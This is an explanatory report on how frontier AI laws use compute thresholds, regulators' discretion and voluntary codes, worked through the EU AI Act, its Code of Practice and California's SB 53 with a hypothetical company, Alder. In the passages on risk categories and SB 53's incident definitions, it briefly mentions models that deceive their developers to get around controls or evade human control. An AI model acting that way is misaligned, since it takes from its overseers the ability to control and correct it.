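# Fixed Thresholds, Regulators' Discretion and Voluntary Codes in Frontier AI Regulation

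## Thresholds, discretion and codes: the three tools and their history

Frontier AI regulation is law aimed at the most capable general-purpose AI models, those that match or exceed the best systems of their day across a wide variety of tasks. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have passed such laws, which differ considerably in what they require but draw on the same three tools. A *threshold* is a number written into law, such as an amount of computing power or $500 million in revenue, that triggers duties. *Discretion* is an authority's power to use its own judgement in choosing between lawful decisions, such as whether the law should cover a particular model. *Voluntary codes* and company policies are not binding by themselves, but they supply detail that the statute leaves out.

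Anyone drafting a frontier AI law has to decide which companies it covers, what they must do, and who fills in the details. The technology changes faster than parliaments can amend statutes. The EU's AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption, and ChatGPT appeared roughly halfway through.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and influential account of why frontier AI models are hard to regulate. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model without its developer expecting or noticing them, that the developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing the model once it is in wide use, and that the capabilities soon spread to other models and other people. One danger they described was a model that lets a non-expert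 design and make a biological weapon. If they are right, lawmakers have to decide which models to cover before anyone knows what those models can do.

### Rules, standards and soft law

Legal theory has long distinguished rules from standards. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with motorway driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a *rule*, while an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" is what the paper calls a principle and most lawyers call a *standard*. Drivers know before they set out what the rule allows, but under the standard they judge for themselves and learn later whether the police or a court agrees.

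In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a standard gets its content afterwards. Officials who enforce a pure rule therefore have little discretion, since they only compare conduct with the text, while those who enforce a pure standard have a lot. Schuett and colleagues stress that real laws fall between the two, and that one law can be exact about one duty and vague about the next. How exact a law can be depends on how much people already know. The American manual on laboratory biosafety even prescribes where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks, but there is no equivalent body of settled practice for frontier AI.

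(The word "standard" has a second meaning in EU law, where a *harmonised standard* is a technical document made at the Commission's request. Companies that follow one get a presumption that they conform to the law. On its own, "standard" here means the open-ended legal norm.)

*Soft law* covers guidelines, codes and commitments that are not binding in themselves but can have legal effects. The term describes a rule's legal force, not its precision, so soft law can be as exact as a speed limit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are an example. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission, which enforces these obligations, states that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that departs from them breaks no law by doing so,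 but it risks a dispute with its regulator.

The three tools fit these categories fairly well. A threshold is a rule. A standard gives discretion to the authority that applies it, though an authority may also have discretion to change a rule. Codes and company policies are soft law. A single statute can use all three tools, as the AI Act does. The Act uses a numerical threshold to determine, at least provisionally, which models are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), the class with the heaviest duties. Providers, the Act's word for companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market, have a duty to assess and mitigate those risks, which is a standard. They may use the measures listed in a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

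Lawmakers can also combine a numerical threshold with other criteria to decide what a law covers. *Regulating the AI Frontier* (2023), Toner and Fist's summary of a series of expert workshops, describes two ways to do this. Lawmakers can set a very high threshold and use further criteria to bring in models that fall below it, or they can start with broad coverage and let companies qualify for exemptions. The paper's example of the second approach is American copyright law, which exposes many online companies to liability but protects those that run a proper system for taking down infringing material.

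### Training compute

Most thresholds for models count *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. It measures a quantity of work. (Chip makers' similar-looking figures for operations per second measure speed.)

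For a common type of language model, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate training compute. One is P, the number of parameters, meaning the internal values that training adjusts. The other is D, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, counting repeats. Then:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is approximately the number of operations training uses per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

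Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model from Meta, makes a convenient example because the company published both numbers. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) Meta's researchers give 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is also the figure that the researchers themselves report. It is nearly four times the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP and a little over a third of California's line of 10^26. The same model is therefore presumptively a systemic-risk model in Brussels and falls short of a "frontier model" in Sacramento. Running the formula backwards shows how far apart the lines are. A model of this size crosses the EU's line after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through Meta's training run. To cross California's it would need about 41 trillion.

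The Commission offers the formula only for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, researchers usually count only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does in its tables. A mixture with 400 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would take a tenth of the compute to train as a dense model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text.

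A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours to train. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Whichever method a provider picks, the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move Llama 3.1 405B across the 10^25 threshold, but it might move a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25.

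The formula covers the main run over the training text, but the Act's preamble refers to *cumulative* computation, which also includes later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples of such data and keeps the best ten, the Commission's guidelines include the computation used for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. They exclude computation used only to test the finished model.

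### Legal certainty and effectiveness

Two criteria recur in arguments over the three tools. *Legal certainty* is the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the law requires of them. *Effectiveness*, as used here, means that the law covers the models that pose severe risks and reduces those risks, without also covering many harmless models.

Specific rules are often easier both for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce. This is much of the reason training compute is a popular threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but learns the model's capabilities only during training or later. Schuett and colleagues point out that it makes little sense to impose duties that apply before training on models with certain capabilities, because nobody can tell at that stage which models will have them.

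But they can also conflict, first because lawmakers care about danger, while the threshold measures compute. Schuett and colleagues describe compute as only a proxy for capabilities, and capabilities as only a proxy for risk. Anderljung and colleagues aimed at the risk directly, defining frontier models as highly capable ones that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", but they conceded that the definition was not precise enough for regulatory use. It states exactly what worries lawmakers, but a company's lawyers could argue over it for months. They could settle a FLOP count in an afternoon, at least for most models, but a threshold based on that count may miss the model that does the damage.

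A known threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist note that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and that many customers responded by splitting large payments into smaller ones. They expect AI developers to find similarly creative ways of accounting for compute if strict duties depend on it.

A threshold that picks out the leading models one year may pick out middling ones a few years later, so Toner and Fist want regulators to have authority to update the criteria regularly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, likewise wants definitions that can change as models do. That seems right for effectiveness. But the same authority lets regulators move the threshold past a company that planned around the old one, and by Toner and Fist's account the largest training runs already cost tens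 or hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023.

How much certainty is worth giving up probably depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a company only has to report to the government, wrongly assuming it has crossed the threshold just means filing an unnecessary report. Vagueness is much harder to defend when crossing the threshold leads to large fines or a delayed release.

### From the White House commitments to the EU code

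Soft law came first. On 21 July 2023, after hearings in Congress and a meeting with company heads at the White House, President Biden announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and transparency. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Biden said they had a "fundamental obligation" to ensure that their products were safe, but no statute backed the commitments. That summer, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough.

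A numerical threshold followed within months, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. The order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Schuett and colleagues noted in 2024 that these reporting duties applied to systems more advanced than any then in existence. The order was fragile because a president can revoke an executive order without asking Congress, and President Trump did so in January 2025. The 10^26 figure outlived the order in state law, where California and New York both adopted it.

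In December 2023 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to set the AI Act's threshold for systemic-risk models at 10^25, a tenth of the American one. The deal also let the Commission designate further models case by case. Sexton notes that the California and New York laws do not explicitly provide such a power. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Sexton cites, at least 30 models had crossed the EU threshold by June 2025, while only a handful were thought to have crossed the American one.

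Companies kept making voluntary promises after legislation was under way. In May 2024, the month the AI Act received final approval, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish *safety frameworks*, which are written policies on how each company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The idea came from within the industry. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024.

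The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with many of its duties still in general terms, and filling in the details took another year. Independent experts submitted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, from the digital-policy project CADE. Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, this code had a statutory basis from the start, because the Act provides for codes of practice as a way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's guidelines came eight days later. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible vice-president, said that they helped companies innovate with confidence "by providing legal certainty", as quoted in EUbusiness's *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies, however, and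 they appeared only fifteen days before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

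## How the EU AI Act combines the three

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are in Articles 51 to 56. Article 51 sets the threshold. Together with Article 52, it also gives the Commission discretion to add models below the threshold, exempt models above it and change the threshold itself. Articles 53 and 55 impose the duties, most of which are broad standards, and Article 56 provides for a voluntary code to fill in the detail. The EU amended Article 56 in July 2026, so older summaries of it are wrong on at least one important point.

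Alder, a hypothetical Canadian company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a language model (the main training run, over a large body of text). It then uses another 2 × 10^24 FLOP on later training, including fine-tuning and producing synthetic data, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder wants to sell access to the model in the EU.

### The presumption above 10^25

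Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The legal test is therefore one of relative capability, and abilities that would have qualified a model in 2024 may no longer qualify one in 2026. The article mentions benchmarks and other technical tools for evaluating capabilities but does not specify which to use.

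Article 51(2) sets a threshold that companies can calculate. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the text in force with the 2026 amendments, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The presumption applies automatically unless the provider proves otherwise.

Alder's pre-training compute is a tenth below the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. But the Act counts cumulative training compute, and Alder reaches the threshold halfway through its later training. A company that counted only pre-training would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to report.

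Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) also covers a model below the threshold if its capabilities are among the best, because the presumption is only one way to establish that. But the Commission does not seem to expect companies to classify their models on this basis. Its *General FAQ* calls Article 51(1)(a) the "compute threshold condition", which suggests that in practice classification under it will depend almost entirely on the threshold and that the Commission will deal with other models individually.

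### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52(1) requires a provider whose model meets the condition to notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the article in a marked-up copy of the Act. The two weeks run from when the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Providers usually know beforehand, because they plan their compute before they use it. If Alder planned both stages of training from the outset, it may have had to notify the Commission before it trained anything. If its managers approved the later training only after they had seen the pre-trained model, the two weeks run from that decision.

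If the Commission learns of a model that its provider has not reported, it may formally designate the model as a systemic-risk model. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

With its notification, a provider may submit arguments that the model does not belong in the class. Under Article 52(2), the provider must show with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. (Systemic risks are, roughly, risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, affect the EU as a whole and can spread at scale.) If the provider fails to prove this, Article 52(3) obliges the Commission to reject the arguments, so the model stays in the class in doubtful cases.

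The presumption concerns a model's capabilities, while the rebuttal concerns its risks. But according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an article on a law-firm blog, the Commission's guidelines expect providers to argue from what the model can do. Pointing to the filters on its chatbot would therefore probably not help Alder. Test results showing that its model is well behind the leaders would be more useful, and Alder may have them, because so many models have crossed the threshold that a company which has only just done so is unlikely to be at the front.

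Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider's rebuttal and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime. The provider therefore has to prepare as if the Commission will reject the rebuttal.

### Designation and changes to the threshold

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of models in the first group. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, describes these decisions as a complement to the threshold and requires "an overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII.

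There are seven of these criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance company's copy of the annex:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
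- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex gives its criteria no weights and sets no minimum score. The discretionary route does include one numerical threshold of its own, under the criterion of reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Crossing this threshold only helps to satisfy that one criterion.

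Suppose Alder had stopped training at 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and sold its model to 12,000 European businesses. The presumption would not apply, and Alder would not have to notify the Commission on the basis of compute. The Commission could still designate the model, but would have to explain why the model's impact was equivalent to that of one above the threshold. Six months after the designation, Alder could ask for a reassessment if it gave "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision. If the Commission kept the designation, Alder would have to wait another six months before asking again.

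The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of a law and that Parliament or the Council can veto. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt such acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission must therefore update the thresholds when necessary, but it decides when that is. In a published Q&A, it says it could adjust the figure or introduce additional thresholds.

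Under Article 97, Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by another three. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal, and either can revoke it at any time. If the Commission raised the threshold to 3 × 10^25, the presumption would no longer apply to Alder's model, though the Commission could still designate it. Such a change would take at least a few months, unless both institutions said early that they would not object.

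### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, whether or not its model is in the systemic-risk class. It has to:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its test results, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
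- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for respecting rightholders who have opted out of having their works mined for data;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Article 54 also requires a company from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there, so Alder would need one. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and deals with the authorities.

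Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they lose both exemptions if the model is in the systemic-risk class. Crossing the threshold therefore adds more duties for a company that releases its model openly than for one that sells access.

Article 55 sets out the additional duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must also track serious incidents, report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

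These are standards in the lawyers' sense. Article 55 does not specify a test that Alder must run, a level of risk it may accept or a number of days it has to report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027. In the meantime, a provider has to know what "adequate" means, and most of the available detail is in the code.

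### What the code contains

Different groups of independent experts wrote the three chapters of the Code of Practice. The European Commission explains that the transparency and copyright chapters address the obligations in Article 53 and that any provider can use them. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The copyright chapter commits signatories to practical steps such as obeying websites' machine-readable instructions to crawlers. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, a law firm's summary, also lists a contact point for complaints.

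The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is by far the longest and is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. Its ten commitments together describe a cycle.

A signatory starts with its safety framework, which must cover how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also use a structured method to look for other risks.

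In the next step, *evaluation*, the signatory tests the model, gathers other evidence and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or the signatory searched properly and found nobody qualified.

The signatory then makes the *acceptance decision*. For each risk, it defines tiers in advance, usually levels of capability, and decides which would be unacceptable. It compares the model with these tiers, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must not go ahead, and has to add safeguards and assess the model again. This is the strongest commitment in the chapter, but each signatory chooses and justifies its own tiers, so two signatories could get the same test results and make different decisions while both comply with the code.

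The signatory writes all this up in a *model report*, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can send the report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released, as it would under a licensing system.

After release, the company monitors the model and files *incident reports*. Article 55 requires these reports "without undue delay", and the code sets exact deadlines for signatories. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that the model was, or probably was, involved.

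### What signing does in law

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider can show that it complies in three ways. It may rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. It may follow a harmonised standard, which "grants providers the presumption of conformity" for the obligations the standard covers. Or it may demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

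In these two articles only harmonised standards carry that presumption, but commentators often attribute it to the code as well. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that signatories would have this presumption, so that regulators "will assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance". In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting more carefully called the safety chapter "a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, states that these codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

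A harmonised standard and the code differ in who bears the burden of proof. Alder might sign the code and follow each step, yet its tests might miss a dangerous capability that better methods, already in use elsewhere, would have found. If a harmonised standard had prescribed those tests, Alder would be presumed to have met its duty to evaluate the model unless the Commission showed otherwise. Under the code, Alder could offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission could still conclude that the tests did not meet Article 55's requirement to reflect "the state of the art".

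In most cases this will probably matter less than it sounds, because a regulator that has publicly called a code adequate would look foolish if it fined a company for following it faithfully. But a signatory has no legal guarantee against such a fine, and it can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard appears.

Signing does not turn the code's commitments into statutory duties either. The Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, but missing a commitment is not in itself an infringement. If Alder reported a death on the twelfth day instead of the tenth, the legal issue would still be whether it had reported without undue delay. But Alder would struggle to explain why a deadline it had accepted was too short.

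### What the 2026 amendments changed

Until 27 July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law, and so give the code "general validity within the Union". The Act did not specify what this would mean for a company that had not signed. Regulation 2026/1744 removed the power because, according to the European Union, it was "not strictly necessary" to approve codes with such limited legal effect by implementing act.

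The Commission must still assess whether a code adequately covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and publish the result. Previously, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, made this assessment jointly. Now the Commission makes it, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Because the AI Office is part of the Commission, the main effect is that the Board is now an adviser rather than a joint assessor, although it still helps to monitor how well the code works. The Commission and the Board had already confirmed in August 2025, under the old rules, that the present code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

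After the amendment, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to providers who do not adhere to "an approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Recital 41 suggests that providers may rely on codes "assessed as adequate", and a court would probably read "approved" in light of that. The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but evidently means Article 55(2).

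The legislators kept the Commission's other power, in Article 56(9), to write common rules itself by implementing act if the code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or is assessed as inadequate. The experts finished the code after the Act's target date of 2 May 2025 but before the August deadline, so the Commission could now use this power only after an adverse assessment. Common rules, unlike the code, would bind every provider. Drafters and signatories therefore have some reason to keep the code adequate, because a poor one could lead to binding rules that they did not write.

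### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied without formal enforcement for their first year. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to signatories and non-signatories alike.

The Commission's mildest power, under Article 91, is to request information. It can require a provider to hand over the documentation required by Articles 53 and 55 and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

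If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out the details. The Commission can seek access to source code and to the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and it can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators try.

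Article 93 then allows the Commission to "request" three kinds of corrective measure, though a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The Commission can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but this part of the article omits Article 55, which contains the heaviest duties. It can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, for which the text requires only that this be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, Article 93 requires more evidence to request an extra safeguard than to request that the model be taken off the market. The general principle that EU measures must be proportionate should prevent that result, but no court has yet had to apply it here.

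A provider can also volunteer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding by decision.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that on first examination the provider appears to have broken the Act. The Act's articles on general-purpose models contain no such power, so a company that received such an order might well challenge its legal basis.

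According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a notice from the Commission, the AI Office intends to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and may turn to these formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. The Office does not depend entirely on what companies choose to tell it, because businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission about its provider through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

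### Fines and how the code affects them

Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. For Alder, with €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it infringed the Act, gave false or incomplete information, refused access to its model or failed to carry out a measure under Article 93.

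Before fining a provider, the Commission has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which the implementing regulation limits to 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

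When the Commission sets the amount of a fine, it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Those commitments give no immunity from fines, and Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower the amount. The natural reading is that a company that signed the code and tried in good faith to follow it should pay less. A company that signed and then ignored its commitments is in a weaker position, because the code set out exactly what it should have done, which makes negligence easier to prove.

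### Three choices for Alder

Alder can choose whether to sign the code, but it must notify the Commission either way. It also has the duties in Article 53, however the Commission classifies its model.

If Alder signs the code, it has to complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and show it to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. It then assesses the four compulsory risks and any others it finds, arranges outside evaluation, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own criteria, and delivers its model report by the release date. After release, it monitors the model and meets the incident deadlines. This is a lot of work for a company whose model is only 10% over the threshold, but Alder does not have to invent its own method and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

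If Alder *does not sign* the code, Article 55 still applies in full, but Alder has to show how its own practices satisfy each duty. It might use an existing safety framework and add whatever is missing. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest comparing the result with the code. Alder could set a different incident deadline or organise its testing differently if it can defend the choice. The risk is that it learns whether its alternative is "adequate" only after the Commission has examined it, when the model may already have been on sale for months.

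If Alder *rebuts* the presumption, it sends its arguments with the notification and should start on the Article 55 duties anyway. It can also sign the code, since signing does not concede that the model belongs in the class. If the Commission rejects the arguments, Alder can challenge the decision in the EU courts. The right to ask for reassessment after six months may not help, because Article 52(5) grants it only to providers whose models the Commission has designated, and Alder's model entered the class through the presumption.

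If the Commission accepts the arguments, Alder keeps only the ordinary duties in Articles 53 and 54. That might not last, because Alder's case would depend on its model being well behind the leading ones, and another round of training could close the gap.

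## How the United States and South Korea combine them

Alder's model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, falls in the EU's most strictly regulated class but reaches only about a ninth of the threshold in California and New York. Alder could sell it in both states without publishing a safety framework or filing reports under their frontier AI laws. Congress has bills pending but has not passed a general statute on frontier models, so binding American safety rules for these models come mostly from the states. The federal government has relied largely on companies' promises.

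### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a more demanding bill the year before. It took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) sets two thresholds. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

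Like the EU, California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, although its text does not mention synthetic data. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it intends to use that much compute. If Alder started training a successor planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer from the first day, and its revenues would make it a large one.

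In California the threshold is conclusive. A developer above it cannot argue that its model is harmless, as it could under EU law, and no state authority can designate a dangerous model below it. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

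*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

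All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law's central requirement is that these large developers have a safety framework.

#### A framework the company writes itself

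A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no minimum for any of these and, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

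If Alder wrote in its framework that it would test whether every new model could help with biological weapons before release, skipping the test would break California law, even though the state does not itself require the test. A California Senate press release from the office of Scott Wiener, the bill's author, describes SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments that companies had already made. On this point California is stricter than the EU, where missing a commitment in the Code of Practice is not in itself an infringement.

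The company can, however, rewrite the promise without anyone's approval. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Alder could therefore lawfully drop its biological test, provided it changed the framework before releasing an untested model. The law may also lead cautious legal departments to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to breach.

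#### Incidents and penalties

A frontier developer must report a *critical safety incident* to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If thieves copied Alder's weights and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require a report of the theft, whereas a signatory of the EU's code would have five days to report it.

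The Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Grounds include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements about risk and failing to follow the framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU's maximum for a company of about that size is €15 million. Several violations could cost more, but the statute has no rule for counting them, so a company that ignored its framework for a month might have committed one violation or thirty.

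The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would still have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but it would face no civil penalty under that section for failing to do so.

#### Who can change the definitions

An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the committee's analysis, legislators removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

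By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the technology, and send recommendations to the legislature. Only the legislature can act on them. The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour a numerical threshold like the current one over a test based on capabilities, even if the threshold covers the wrong models.

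The Office of Emergency Services has one significant discretionary power, which is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated federal standard complies with the state's reporting section as long as it meets that standard, and violates SB 53 if it does not.

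This route could make federal soft law binding, because a company that opted into a guidance document with no penalties of its own would face California's penalties for violating it. But the route applies only to SB 53's section on incidents, so a developer would still have to publish and follow its framework. Congress could displace more of SB 53 by passing a statute that overrode it.

### New York's rule-making office and Illinois's auditors

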